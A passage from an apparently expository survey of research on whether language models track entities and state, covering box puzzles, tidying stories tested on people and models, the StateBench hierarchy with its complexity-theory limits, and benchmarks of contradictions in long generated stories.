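| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 | 22 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 | 41 |

Additional training on code helped in all three pairs shown here. At 70 billion parameters, the benefit grew with the number of updates, from 5 percentage points after one to 19 after four. We would expect this if training on code improved the tracking itself and not just the model's grasp of the task. The effect was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, where even the code version did no better than the random baseline once an update had affected the box. Additional training on mathematics did not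 consistently help, but some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

Llama 2 70B does fairly well without the additional training on code, so specialised training isn't necessary at that size. But developers now commonly include some code in the training data of general-purpose models, so this result doesn't show that training on text alone is enough.

In their 2024 study, Kim and colleagues count an item as non-trivial if at least one update affected the box. This category includes some items that a model can solve by repeating the opening description, because a second update can reverse the first. The original Llama's accuracy drops from 98% with no updates to 1% after one, then rises to 11% after two. A model that always repeats the opening description would show the same pattern, since one update always changes a box. The earlier split between changed and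 unchanged boxes is therefore safer.

Low scores can also mislead, because some apparent tracking errors are formatting errors. When Kim and colleagues used a program that forced the models to answer in the required format, Llama 2 70B's overall score rose from 55% to 62%. The number of updates is also only one measure of difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) instead grades puzzles by the algebraic structure of their updates.

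### Short stories and human readers

Neither study measured how well people do. Kim and Schuster reported that they could easily solve the puzzles themselves as long as they could see the text. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that solving the puzzles is closer to executing a program than to reading, and that people would struggle without extra time or a pencil. They therefore wrote a program that generates short stories about someone tidying her room, and tested people and models on the stories.

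The stories have five levels of complexity. At level 1, the character puts one object in one place. At level 2, she moves one object between two places. Level 3 has two objects and three places, level 4 has three of each, and level 5 has four of each. In one level 4 story, Anna puts a postcard into the box and notices a scarf in the basket. She moves the scarf to the drawer, finds a watch there, and puts the watch into the box. The question is where the postcard is.

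Drożdż and Heilbron measured tracking in two ways. The *explicit* measure is an open question, which people and models answer by completing a sentence such as "The key is in the ...". The *implicit* measure uses two continuations of the story, one in which the character later picks up the object from where it is and one in which she picks it up from somewhere else. People choose between the two, and a model passes if it gives the correct continuation the higher probability.

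Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers online. Each completed 18 explicit and 18 implicit trials with stories from levels 1 to 4, plus ten filler trials about other details, which discouraged people from looking only for locations. Participants had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question. For each measure, Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit measure and 43 for the implicit one.

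These readers were right 75.3% of the time on the explicit measure and 79.3% on the implicit one. Their accuracy fell between level 1 and level 4, from 87.2% to 65.0% on the explicit measure and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the implicit one. The object's position in the story made no significant difference, so Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the decline to the complexity of the situation and not to how long ago the object was last mentioned.

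The models included Pythia, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 1 to 32 billion. On the implicit measure, Pythia's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 53.5% to 89.6%. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Pythia reached the human level at 410 million parameters, far below the sizes at which the box studies had found robust tracking. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were close to perfect at every level.

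To check whether models were relying on familiar combinations, such as keys in boxes, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words like "kel" or improbable things like a volcano or justice. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original. The substitution did affect the models, which gave the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that the models track entities through the structure of the discourse, and that earlier estimates of how large a model must be to do this may reflect the demands of the box format.

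### Whether the stories require tracking

The claim about 410 million parameters is based only on the implicit measure. On the explicit measure, models without instruction training scored at or below chance. OLMo 2 models with instruction training scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model still scored below the human average, but its average includes level 5, which people did not attempt. Drożdż and Heilbron prefer the implicit measure for small models because answering an open question takes skills besides tracking. That is reasonable, but it is also easier to score well on the implicit measure.

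With two options, guessing is right 50% of the time. Someone who knew the answer on 59% of the trials and guessed on the rest would score about 79.5%, which is roughly the human result. Chance is harder to define for the explicit questions because it depends on the story. A level 1 story names only one place, so a reader who repeats it is always right. Guessing among the places in the story is right half the time at level 2 and a third of the time at levels 3 and 4.

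The more serious problem is that the stories allow a shortcut: a reader can answer with the last place named with the object. This rule solves all 22 example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, eleven for each measure. It works because the text explicitly states every move an object makes. The stories therefore fail Kim and Schuster's second requirement, since a single sentence reveals where the object is.

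The implicit measure often requires even less. Only two of the eleven printed pairs have a wrong continuation that uses a place where the object had been earlier. The other nine use a place where the object had never been, and in three of those the story doesn't mention the place at all. A model could reject these nine continuations just by associating the object with the places it had been, without knowing which was the latest.

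The controls do not block the shortcut of answering with the last place named with the object. This rule works as well for a "kel" as for a key, so the invented words only rule out reliance on general knowledge about keys. Varying the object's position in the story guards against a cruder rule, naming the last place in the whole story. This control only partly works, because in the printed level 4 stories the first and third objects end up in the same place. If the other stories follow the same templates, the cruder rule would answer 14 of each person's 18 explicit questions correctly (78%), slightly more than the human average.

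The situation models that Drożdż and Heilbron have in mind are supposed to combine several events into one situation, and a reader can find the latest statement about an object without doing that. A defender of the study could reply that finding this statement is still a good way to know where the object is, and that people may do the same. It also takes some competence, since the smallest Pythia model was barely better than chance.

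### Where an object is and what a box contains

Saying what a place contains requires more of the reader than saying where an object is. In the story about Anna, the reader can answer "Where is the watch?" from the last sentence that mentions the watch. To answer "What is in the box?", the reader must combine the postcard from the beginning with the watch from the end. To answer "What is in the drawer?", the reader must include the scarf and leave out the watch, although the text connects both with the drawer.

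The scoring widens the gap. Suppose a model places each object correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. It will score 80% on questions about where an object is, but at most 0.8³, or about 51%, on questions about what is in a box that holds three objects, because one missing object makes the whole answer wrong.

The stories and the box puzzles differ in several ways besides naturalness. The stories have at most four objects instead of a dozen or more, each question is about one object, and the implicit measure has two options. Any of these differences could explain why a much smaller model succeeds on the stories. To find out whether natural wording matters, we could ask what each place contains in the stories, or where each object is in the box puzzles. We could also add a sentence in which Anna empties the box into the bag, so that the shortcut would give the wrong place for the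 postcard.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, provides a partial comparison. Its organisers turned the box puzzles into a choice among five continuations (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Some of the wrong options repeat the box's earlier contents, the contents of a neighbouring box or the result of the latest update. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports scores of 28% for the baseline model and 36% for the best new model, where guessing would give 20%. These low scores show that multiple choice doesn't by itself make the box puzzles easy for small models. They don't refute the claim about 410 million parameters, because Pythia was trained on thousands of times more data.

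When models are scored by comparing probabilities, even scores like these need to be checked against those of an untrained model. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that models of another type, which learn by filling in masked words, score about 42% on the same task before any training, because the scoring method favours some answers for their length and the frequency of their words. One sign of this bias was that the models did worst on boxes that no update had affected and best on boxes with five updates. The smallest Pythia model's score of 53.5% suggests that the stories don't have a large bias of this kind, but it doesn't replace testing an untrained model.

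The comparison with people is also imperfect. More than a tenth of their answers to explicit level 1 questions were wrong, even though those stories contain only one object and one place. They were probably inattentive or short of time, rather than unable to remember where the book was. They also read under time pressure and apparently answered from memory, while a transformer can access every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text. On the other hand, excluding the lowest scorers raised the human average, making it harder for models to beat. The large models clearly beat timed readers on these stories, but we don't know whether they would beat people who could reread them.

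### What a high score leaves open

A high score on non-trivial items rules out specific explanations. A model that correctly lists the contents of changed boxes isn't just repeating the opening description. If it also succeeds with new wording and new objects, it isn't relying on familiar phrases. If it succeeds when someone moves the contents of a box without naming them, it must somehow have determined what those contents were. This last result is the most valuable because a version of the rule that solves the stories also works on the basic puzzles. Every basic instruction names the objects it affects, so a solver could look up the last instruction for each object and list the objects those instructions leave in the box.

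These results don't show whether the model maintains a state as it reads or works it out only when asked. A model that writes out its reasoning could keep the state in the text, so a test that allows only a one-word answer is more informative about the activations. Kim and Schuster also acknowledge that the puzzles require other abilities, such as interpreting the sentences correctly, so two models may score differently even if they track entities equally well.

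A model can answer correctly while applying an instruction wrongly. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that after an instruction to remove a jar from Box 2, models tend to suppress the jar as an answer for every box. This causes no wrong answers on the original benchmark, because it contains only one jar.

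## What theory allows and what happens after thousands of updates

In the basic box puzzles and the tidying stories, each update names an object and its new place, so a solver needs only the latest update about that object. Many other changes depend on the earlier state. If Alice and Bob swap seats, we can place Alice only if we know where Bob was sitting.

In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal use this difference to sort updates into four levels of difficulty. Each level matches something a programmer can do to a variable.

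| Type of update | Code | How to find the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | find the line that sets x |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | find the last line that sets x |
| Self-referring | `x = x + 5` | add up the changes since x last received a fixed value |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | follow the value from variable to variable |

A short sequence shows why swaps are harder.

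| Instruction | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Swap a and b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Swap b and c | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Swap a and b | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The last line that mentions a contains no number, and the only line that gives a number for a gives the wrong one. We can still find the final value of a by working backwards. It was in b before the last swap and in c before the second-to-last swap, and c started as 3. But we can't do these lookups independently, because each result determines which variable to look up next.

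Additions are easier because their order doesn't matter, so we can count how often each amount occurs and work out the total. The order of swaps does matter. The first two swaps in the table leave a with 2, but if we swap b and c first and then a and b, a ends up with 3.

The tipping sentence from the box puzzles also belongs to the hardest level, because three tips can swap the contents of two boxes if a third box is empty.

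The ranking rests on a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It implies that we can build any system with finitely many states as a cascade of simple parts, where each part's behaviour may depend on the state of the parts before it. For values written once, the parts are latches that can change only once. Overwriting requires switches that can change repeatedly, and self-reference adds counters that wrap around like a clock. Swaps among up to four variables break down into these switches and counters, but swaps among five or more do not, which is why the theoretical limits on swaps begin at five.

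### What a fixed number of layers can do

A transformer performs many calculations in parallel, but its fixed number of layers limits how many it can perform one after another. It can process a long list of swaps in fewer consecutive steps than one per swap by combining neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combining neighbouring rearrangements, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and 64,000 take 16. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network that uses this method will run out of layers if the list is long enough. The theoretical question is whether another method needs only a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

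Complexity theorists ask this about two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and reasonable size whose gates check whether the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simpler gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does in the halving method. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

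Tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no transformer of this kind can track swaps among five objects in texts of every length. The paper then describes training small transformers on such rearrangements.

Whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ was still an open question in November 2026. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a paper from that month, notes that nobody has proved TC⁰ different even from the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. That class contains all of NC¹, so a proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would also have shown that TC⁰ differs from that class.

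The status of the TC⁰ versus NC¹ question was worth checking because AI settled several related questions in autumn 2026. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October. That hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. Most experts expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but the October result shows that such assumptions can fail.

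The assumption about precision matters just as much. In the usual model of its arithmetic, a standard transformer can track only values written once if its numbers have a fixed number of digits, however long the text is. With extra precision inside the attention heads, it can also solve some problems in which values are overwritten, but not all. With logarithmic precision, the upper limit is the self-referring level, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Petty and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer, whose attention heads average only the highest-scoring tokens, can reach that limit.

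### Recurrent models

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that some popular recurrent models have the same limit as transformers, although reading one token at a time and carrying a stored state forward seems ideal for tracking swaps. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba update their state in a way that a computer can calculate for all tokens in parallel, and this keeps them within TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues also found that a small change, making the matrix that updates the state depend on the current token, removes the limit and lets a single layer learn to compose rearrangements.

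Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, has an update matrix of this kind. In theory, it can handle all four levels if the matrix can reverse the sign of part of the stored state (that is, if it can have negative eigenvalues). Without sign reversal, it can handle all overwriting problems and at least some self-referring ones.

Earlier work seemed to rule out the self-referring ones. It had proved that without sign reversal, such a network can't even tell whether it has read an odd or an even number of tokens. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, and Petty and colleagues give a counterexample that depends on rounding. The stored state is a pair of numbers, and each token multiplies it by the matrix

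(1/25) × [16, 12; 12, 9].

With exact arithmetic, multiplying twice gives the same result as multiplying once, so the state stops changing after the first token. But suppose the network rounds every product to the nearest 1/25. The pair (9/25, 8/25) then becomes (10/25, 7/25), and the next token turns it back into (9/25, 8/25). Because the state alternates, the network can tell whether it has read an odd or even number of tokens. Whether an architecture can track something may therefore depend on how the computer rounds.

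### StateBench

Petty and colleagues built a benchmark, StateBench, to test the four levels. Its sequences have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. A program first generates a sequence of swaps and overwrites, then derives the easier versions from it. Suppose x starts at 8 and a swap changes it to 10. In the self-referring version, the line becomes x = x + 2. In the overwriting version, it becomes x = 10. In the written-once version, it becomes x = 8, which repeats the starting value. The four versions therefore have the same variables, with updates in the same places.

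This design makes comparisons between levels fair, but it allows shortcuts on the two easier levels. Any line that sets x gives the answer on the written-once level, and the last such line gives it on the overwriting level. A high score on either level shows that a model can find the right line in a long text, which doesn't require combining updates. Only the self-referring and swap levels consist mainly of non-trivial items.

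Petty and colleagues also measured *sensitivity*, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median is 0.08 on the two easier levels and about 0.75 on the two harder ones. In real Python functions from a code benchmark, sensitivity clustered at both very low and very high values, so some ordinary code seems to require the harder kinds of tracking.

The first experiments used small networks of 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested on up to 64,000. The transformers learned the two easier levels at the training lengths but weren't reliable beyond those lengths, where one version began to fail immediately and another at about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. The Gated DeltaNet models were perfect up to 64,000 assignments on every level except swaps.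 With sign reversal, they handled swaps up to about ten times the training length.

These results fit the theory's ranking of the architectures, but the trained models did less than the theory allows. In principle, a transformer can handle values written once at any length, and Gated DeltaNet with sign reversal can handle swaps at any length. Neither did so after training. The theorems show that suitable parameter settings exist, but training may not find them.

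Open models trained on ordinary text did worse. The largest were two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, one a transformer and the other a hybrid with recurrent layers. Both did well on values written once and reached about 90% on overwriting, with lower scores on longer inputs. Every open model scored at chance on swaps at every input length.

Those scores are generous, because Petty and colleagues presented each sequence in six formats and reported each model's score on its best format. The formats are program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose. The small models were nearly perfect on written-once values presented as magic numbers but close to chance on the same sequences presented as spreadsheet instructions. The updates and correct answers correspond exactly across the two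 formats, so a failure on the spreadsheet version alone doesn't show that a model can't track the values.

### Frontier models on StateBench

Four recent commercial models also took the test: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They wrote out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their performance fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

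Petty and colleagues call these reasoning models, but they don't report how much reasoning the models could write or whether they could run code. Lee (2026) found in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* that both make a large difference on a fresh sample of StateBench items. In the first condition, each model could produce up to 16,384 tokens of output. In the second, the model only listed the changes, one chunk of the text at a time, and an ordinary program applied them. In the third, the model could use a code tool. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

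| Model | Update type | Input tokens | Alone | Hit the output limit | Lists changes only | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Self-referring | 32,000 | 17 | 13 | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | Swap | 32,000 | 4 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Self-referring | 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Swap | 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Self-referring | 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
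| GPT-6 Luna | Swap | 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 29 | 24 |

Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 17 self-referring items that it finished, so its score on these items reflects the output limit rather than a loss of the state. The limit doesn't explain the failures of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which rarely reached it. Four times the space and a higher effort setting raised their scores to at most 4 out of 30. Yet both models could list the changes almost perfectly when they worked in chunks. They evidently understood the individual updates but failed to combine them over a long text, although working in chunks also shortened their input.

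With a code tool, every model got at least 24 items right, so the near-zero scores in the original study suggest that the models had no such tool.

The theoretical limit doesn't explain these failures, because it concerns texts of unbounded length. The halving method needs only 16 rounds for 64,000 swaps, and large transformers have dozens of layers. Lee also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 sequences right when each contained two rearrangements, usually because it copied the latest one as if it were the new state. In theory, a transformer can combine two rearrangements, but this model hadn't learned to do it in its activations, or at least not for this format.

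### Written reasoning as a place to keep the state

When the same model could write out intermediate steps, it solved 96 of the 100 sequences. Written reasoning helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next token. After reading "swap a and b", it can write "a = 2, b = 1, c = 3". It then needs only that line and the next instruction to do the next swap. A fixed number of layers can handle each step, and the model can write more steps for a longer sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer writes a number of steps proportional to the length of its input, it can solve all the problems in the hierarchy, including swaps (again under standard assumptions).

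Lee's longest test of this kind lists five people in five rooms, followed by up to 1,000 lines that each describe two people swapping rooms. Ten models had to work out the final rooms by reasoning, without tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the 1,000-swap documents. Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000. This is roughly 30 tokens per swap at every length, as we would expect if the model was recording each swap in turn.

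Such a result is good evidence that a model can update a written state and can record what it needs. It is weak evidence that the model built a record of the situation in its activations while reading, because the record is in the text. Similarly, when someone solves the box puzzle with a pencil, the finished table doesn't show how much of it they could have kept in their head. A probe wouldn't help much. It could find the state in the activations just after the model has written it down, but a simple function of the input could find it too, so the representation would fail the "learned" condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A model that runs code moves the state even further from its activations, into another program's memory.

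The model and its notes together seem to form a system that represents the situation, and that may be all that matters to someone who only wants reliable answers. This is different from the claim that the model's activations represent the situation, and we can check it without probes or interventions, since anyone can read the notes.

Experimenters who ask for an immediate answer should also confirm that the model wrote nothing before answering, because turning reasoning down doesn't always stop the model from reasoning. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Luna produced a median of about 3,400 reasoning tokens per 1,000-swap document on a task that only required listing the swaps.

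### Stating a claim about tracking

GPT-6.1 Terra solved none of the 1,000-swap documents, even with written reasoning. On average, it placed 1.2 of the five people correctly, fewer than the 1.4 it would have placed by answering that nobody had moved. But when Lee gave the same model 150 questions about the state of things in long conversations, it answered about 95% correctly. Because the results differ this much, a useful claim about whether Terra tracks state specifies the kind of update, the number of updates, the format, and whether the model could write anything before answering.

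The kind of update matters most when we apply a result to stories. If characters walk into named rooms, the latest mention of each character gives their location, so a model's failure on swaps is weak evidence that it can't follow them. Success with named rooms is equally weak evidence that a model can follow a plot in which two people secretly exchange suitcases several times.

Length matters because errors accumulate. If a model applies each swap correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake about 37% of the time. Overwriting a variable repairs an earlier error, but a swap only moves the wrong value somewhere else. In one of Lee's runs, a small model with a trained reader attached misread the 278th of 43,687 rearrangements, and the recorded state was wrong from there to the end. A model that handles almost every update correctly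 can therefore score near zero after tens of thousands of updates. The score after ten or a hundred updates usually better shows whether the model tracks anything.

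## Contradictions in long texts and inconsistent implicit maps

StateBench's sequences are artificial, but language models also contradict themselves in ordinary prose. For example, a model may write a story in which a character has green eyes in chapter 4 and brown eyes in chapter 8. A single genuine contradiction shows that the model either lacks a complete representation of the situation or doesn't always use it.

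A contradiction about eye colour doesn't refute the claim that the model represents much of the situation most of the time. The eye colour may be one of a few details the model lost, or the activations may have encoded the colour correctly while the model wrote something else. Human authors make such mistakes too. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) cites the philosopher David Lewis's example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, which give different locations for Dr Watson's old war wound. Nobody concludes from this that Arthur Conan Doyle had no mental picture of Watson. What we can learn from contradictions depends on how often they occur and what they are about.

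### Contradictions in generated stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt supplies either a plot idea, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. An automated checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini searches each story for 19 types of error. It picks out passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both for each contradiction it reports. In one story, a box of books carries a label from 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother donating the books in the late 1970s, when the character was in middle school.

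The main measure is the number of detected errors per 10,000 words, averaged over stories. Dividing 10,000 by this rate gives the average number of words between errors.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Words per error | Average story length | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 88,000 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 33,000 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 19,000 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
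| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 18,000 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 14,000 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 2,900 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5-Reasoning's rate is about one detected error per novel-length text. These intervals are approximate because the average gives every story equal weight, so an error in a short story raises the rate more than an error in a long one. Pooling the words of all stories instead gives roughly 100,000 words per error for GPT-5-Reasoning and 24,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors per story can also mislead. GPT-4o averaged as few as GPT-5-Reasoning, but only because it wrote about 1,200 words when the prompt asked for at least 8,000.

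The counts are probably also too low. Wan and Chen (2026) point out in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the benchmark's released code counts types of error, not individual errors, so a story that gets three characters' eye colours wrong receives the same score as a story that gets one wrong.

Some of the 19 types, such as shifts in tone and style, don't concern the situation, and a model could produce them while keeping perfect track of the plot. The most common errors do concern the situation, since they involve factual details or the timeline. Many of the factual errors are about things that normally stay the same throughout a story, such as a surname or eye colour. In the StateBench hierarchy, these are values written once, so getting them wrong is a failure to retain or use a fact rather than to update one.

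### Length and position

In the ConStory-Bench results, the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to story length, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Proportional growth is slower than we might expect, because a longer story contains more facts to contradict. If each new sentence had a fixed chance of contradicting each earlier one, doubling the length would quadruple the errors.

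Some of this apparent stability may come from the model used as a judge. Wan and Chen found that a judge given a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words reports far fewer contradictions than the length would suggest. For an early version of their own writing system, the measured rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar proportion between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to the judge being unable to list every contradiction in such a long text. They therefore have it check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them, and report only contradictions that appear in those last words.

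Contradictions are not concentrated at the end of a story either. Li, Guo and colleagues give average positions for seven types of error. For six of them, the original fact appears 20% to 24% of the way through, and the contradiction appears between 34% and 49%. Two points picked at random would on average fall a third and two thirds of the way through. The exception is confusion about the narrator's perspective, where both passages are usually close together near the beginning. The checker might find early contradictions more easily, but nothing here suggests that models gradually lose track of the story.

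For the other six types, the average distance between the two passages is 23% to 31% of the story, or about 2,000 to 3,000 words in a story of 9,000. That is well within the context window of any recent model, so a lack of access to the original statement doesn't explain the error.

Li, Guo and colleagues also measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about the next token, using the entropy of their predictions. Entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 12% for the larger model and 19% for the smaller one. They conclude that the models tend to choose wrongly when they are uncertain, and don't err unknowingly. But contradictions usually occur in sentences that mention names, dates or places, and such details may be hard to predict even when they are right. It would be better to compare the errors with correct sentences that contain the same kinds of detail.

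### The reliability of the checker

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues had a model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors in total. The checker found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists read the same stories, and each found fewer than a fifth of the errors on average. If the checker misses as many errors in ordinary stories, the real intervals between errors are little more than half as long as those in the table.

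False alarms, by contrast, inflate the error counts. The checker reported 72 errors that nobody had planted, or 0.36 per story, though some of these may be real errors that the model made by accident. That rate seems acceptable in stories with five planted errors each, where precision was 88%, but the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5-Reasoning. False alarms must be rarer in those stories, but they could still account for a large share of the reported errors. The low rates reported for the best models could therefore be too high or too low.

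Some contradictions are deliberate. A character may lie about her age, a narrator may be unreliable, or a surprise ending may overturn what the reader believed. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish these from mistakes.

### Newer models

Several groups have since applied versions of the benchmark to newer models, but their results are hard to compare. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same o4-mini judge but only 20 prompts. When stories had to be at least 12,000 words long, GPT-5.4-nano had a rate of 0.08 and GPT-5 a rate of 0.20. These rates correspond to two and five detected errors in about 250,000 words, so the difference may be due to chance.

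Wan and Chen report much higher rates, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for stories of about 10,000 words that each model wrote in one go. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna is 48 times that of the older GPT-5-Reasoning, but most of this gap probably comes from differences in measurement, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 0.66 in the study by Li, Yang and colleagues. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates in the low single digits for a writing system that uses Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Their rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but not as absolute error rates.

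Comparisons within a study also show that written notes can help. Wan and Chen had models write a story chapter by chapter and update a record of each character's location, goals, knowledge and possessions after every chapter. The prompt for the next chapter included this record but not the earlier chapters, which the model could still search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 6.2 to 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 5.4 to 4.9, though a plain running summary lowered it slightly more, to 4.6. The system of Li, Yang and colleagues, which also checks and repairs each scene, halved the rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus at 12,000 words.

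If these models already had a complete internal record and used it reliably, external notes would help little. The improvements are therefore evidence against such a record, but only weak evidence, because the systems also gave the models outlines and chances to correct mistakes.

### Finding contradictions in other people's stories

A model might write consistently without being able to spot an inconsistency in someone else's text. Sclar and colleagues tested the second ability with FlawedFictions, a benchmark of stories with artificial plot holes. Suppose the first act of a fairy tale says that the miller has only one arm. A language model rewrites the whole tale with a two-armed miller, changing whatever else that requires. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the miller has one arm in the first act and two in the rest.

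A language model filtered out cases where the change caused no contradiction, and at least three people then checked each remaining story. They accepted about 70% of roughly 300 stories. The benchmark pairs these 207 flawed stories with 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words. One score measures whether a model correctly detects if a story contains a contradiction, and a second also requires it to identify the conflicting sentences. The table also includes results for a separate set of 200 stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words.

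| | Short: contradiction or not | Short: with location | Long: contradiction or not | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no contradiction" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |

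On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the nine undergraduate English majors used for comparison. On the long ones, no model did much better than always answering "no contradiction", even though the stories averaged only 2,700 words. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high on the short stories, its score for locating contradictions fell from 0.52 to 0.47. All these models are now old, and their scores may not be a good guide to how current models perform.

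Sclar and colleagues suggest that length has this effect partly because the number of sentence pairs that might conflict grows with the square of the number of sentences. A story of 50 sentences has 1,225 pairs, and a story of 200 has 19,900. Models also misjudged what counted as a contradiction. They miscounted the living characters, took a bluff for an inconsistency, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. The students were less likely to raise a false alarm but more likely to overlook a real contradiction.

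A model's failure to detect contradictions is only weak evidence that it doesn't track the situation. A reader could keep a perfect record of the situation by overwriting it with whatever the latest sentence states. This reader would answer every question about the current state correctly but would never notice that the miller has an arm he lacked earlier. To notice, the reader would have to compare the new sentence with the old record before replacing it. Success at detecting contradictions isn't conclusive evidence of tracking either. In FlawedFictions, only the flawed stories contain sentences that a language model rewrote, so a model might identify some of them by a change of style.

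Sclar and colleagues then used their best detector on short texts written by other models. It flagged contradictions in 14% of human-written fairy tales and in 27% to 53% of the models' modern retellings of them. For the summarization task, it flagged 31% of the original tales and at least 45% of the summaries. Many of the contradictions flagged in the originals are presumably false alarms, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

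In one of the original tales, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left the brothers out of its summary, so the dragon chases the prince when he should still be asleep. The model may have represented the events correctly and produced this contradiction by leaving out one that the reader needed.

### Small changes to a conversation

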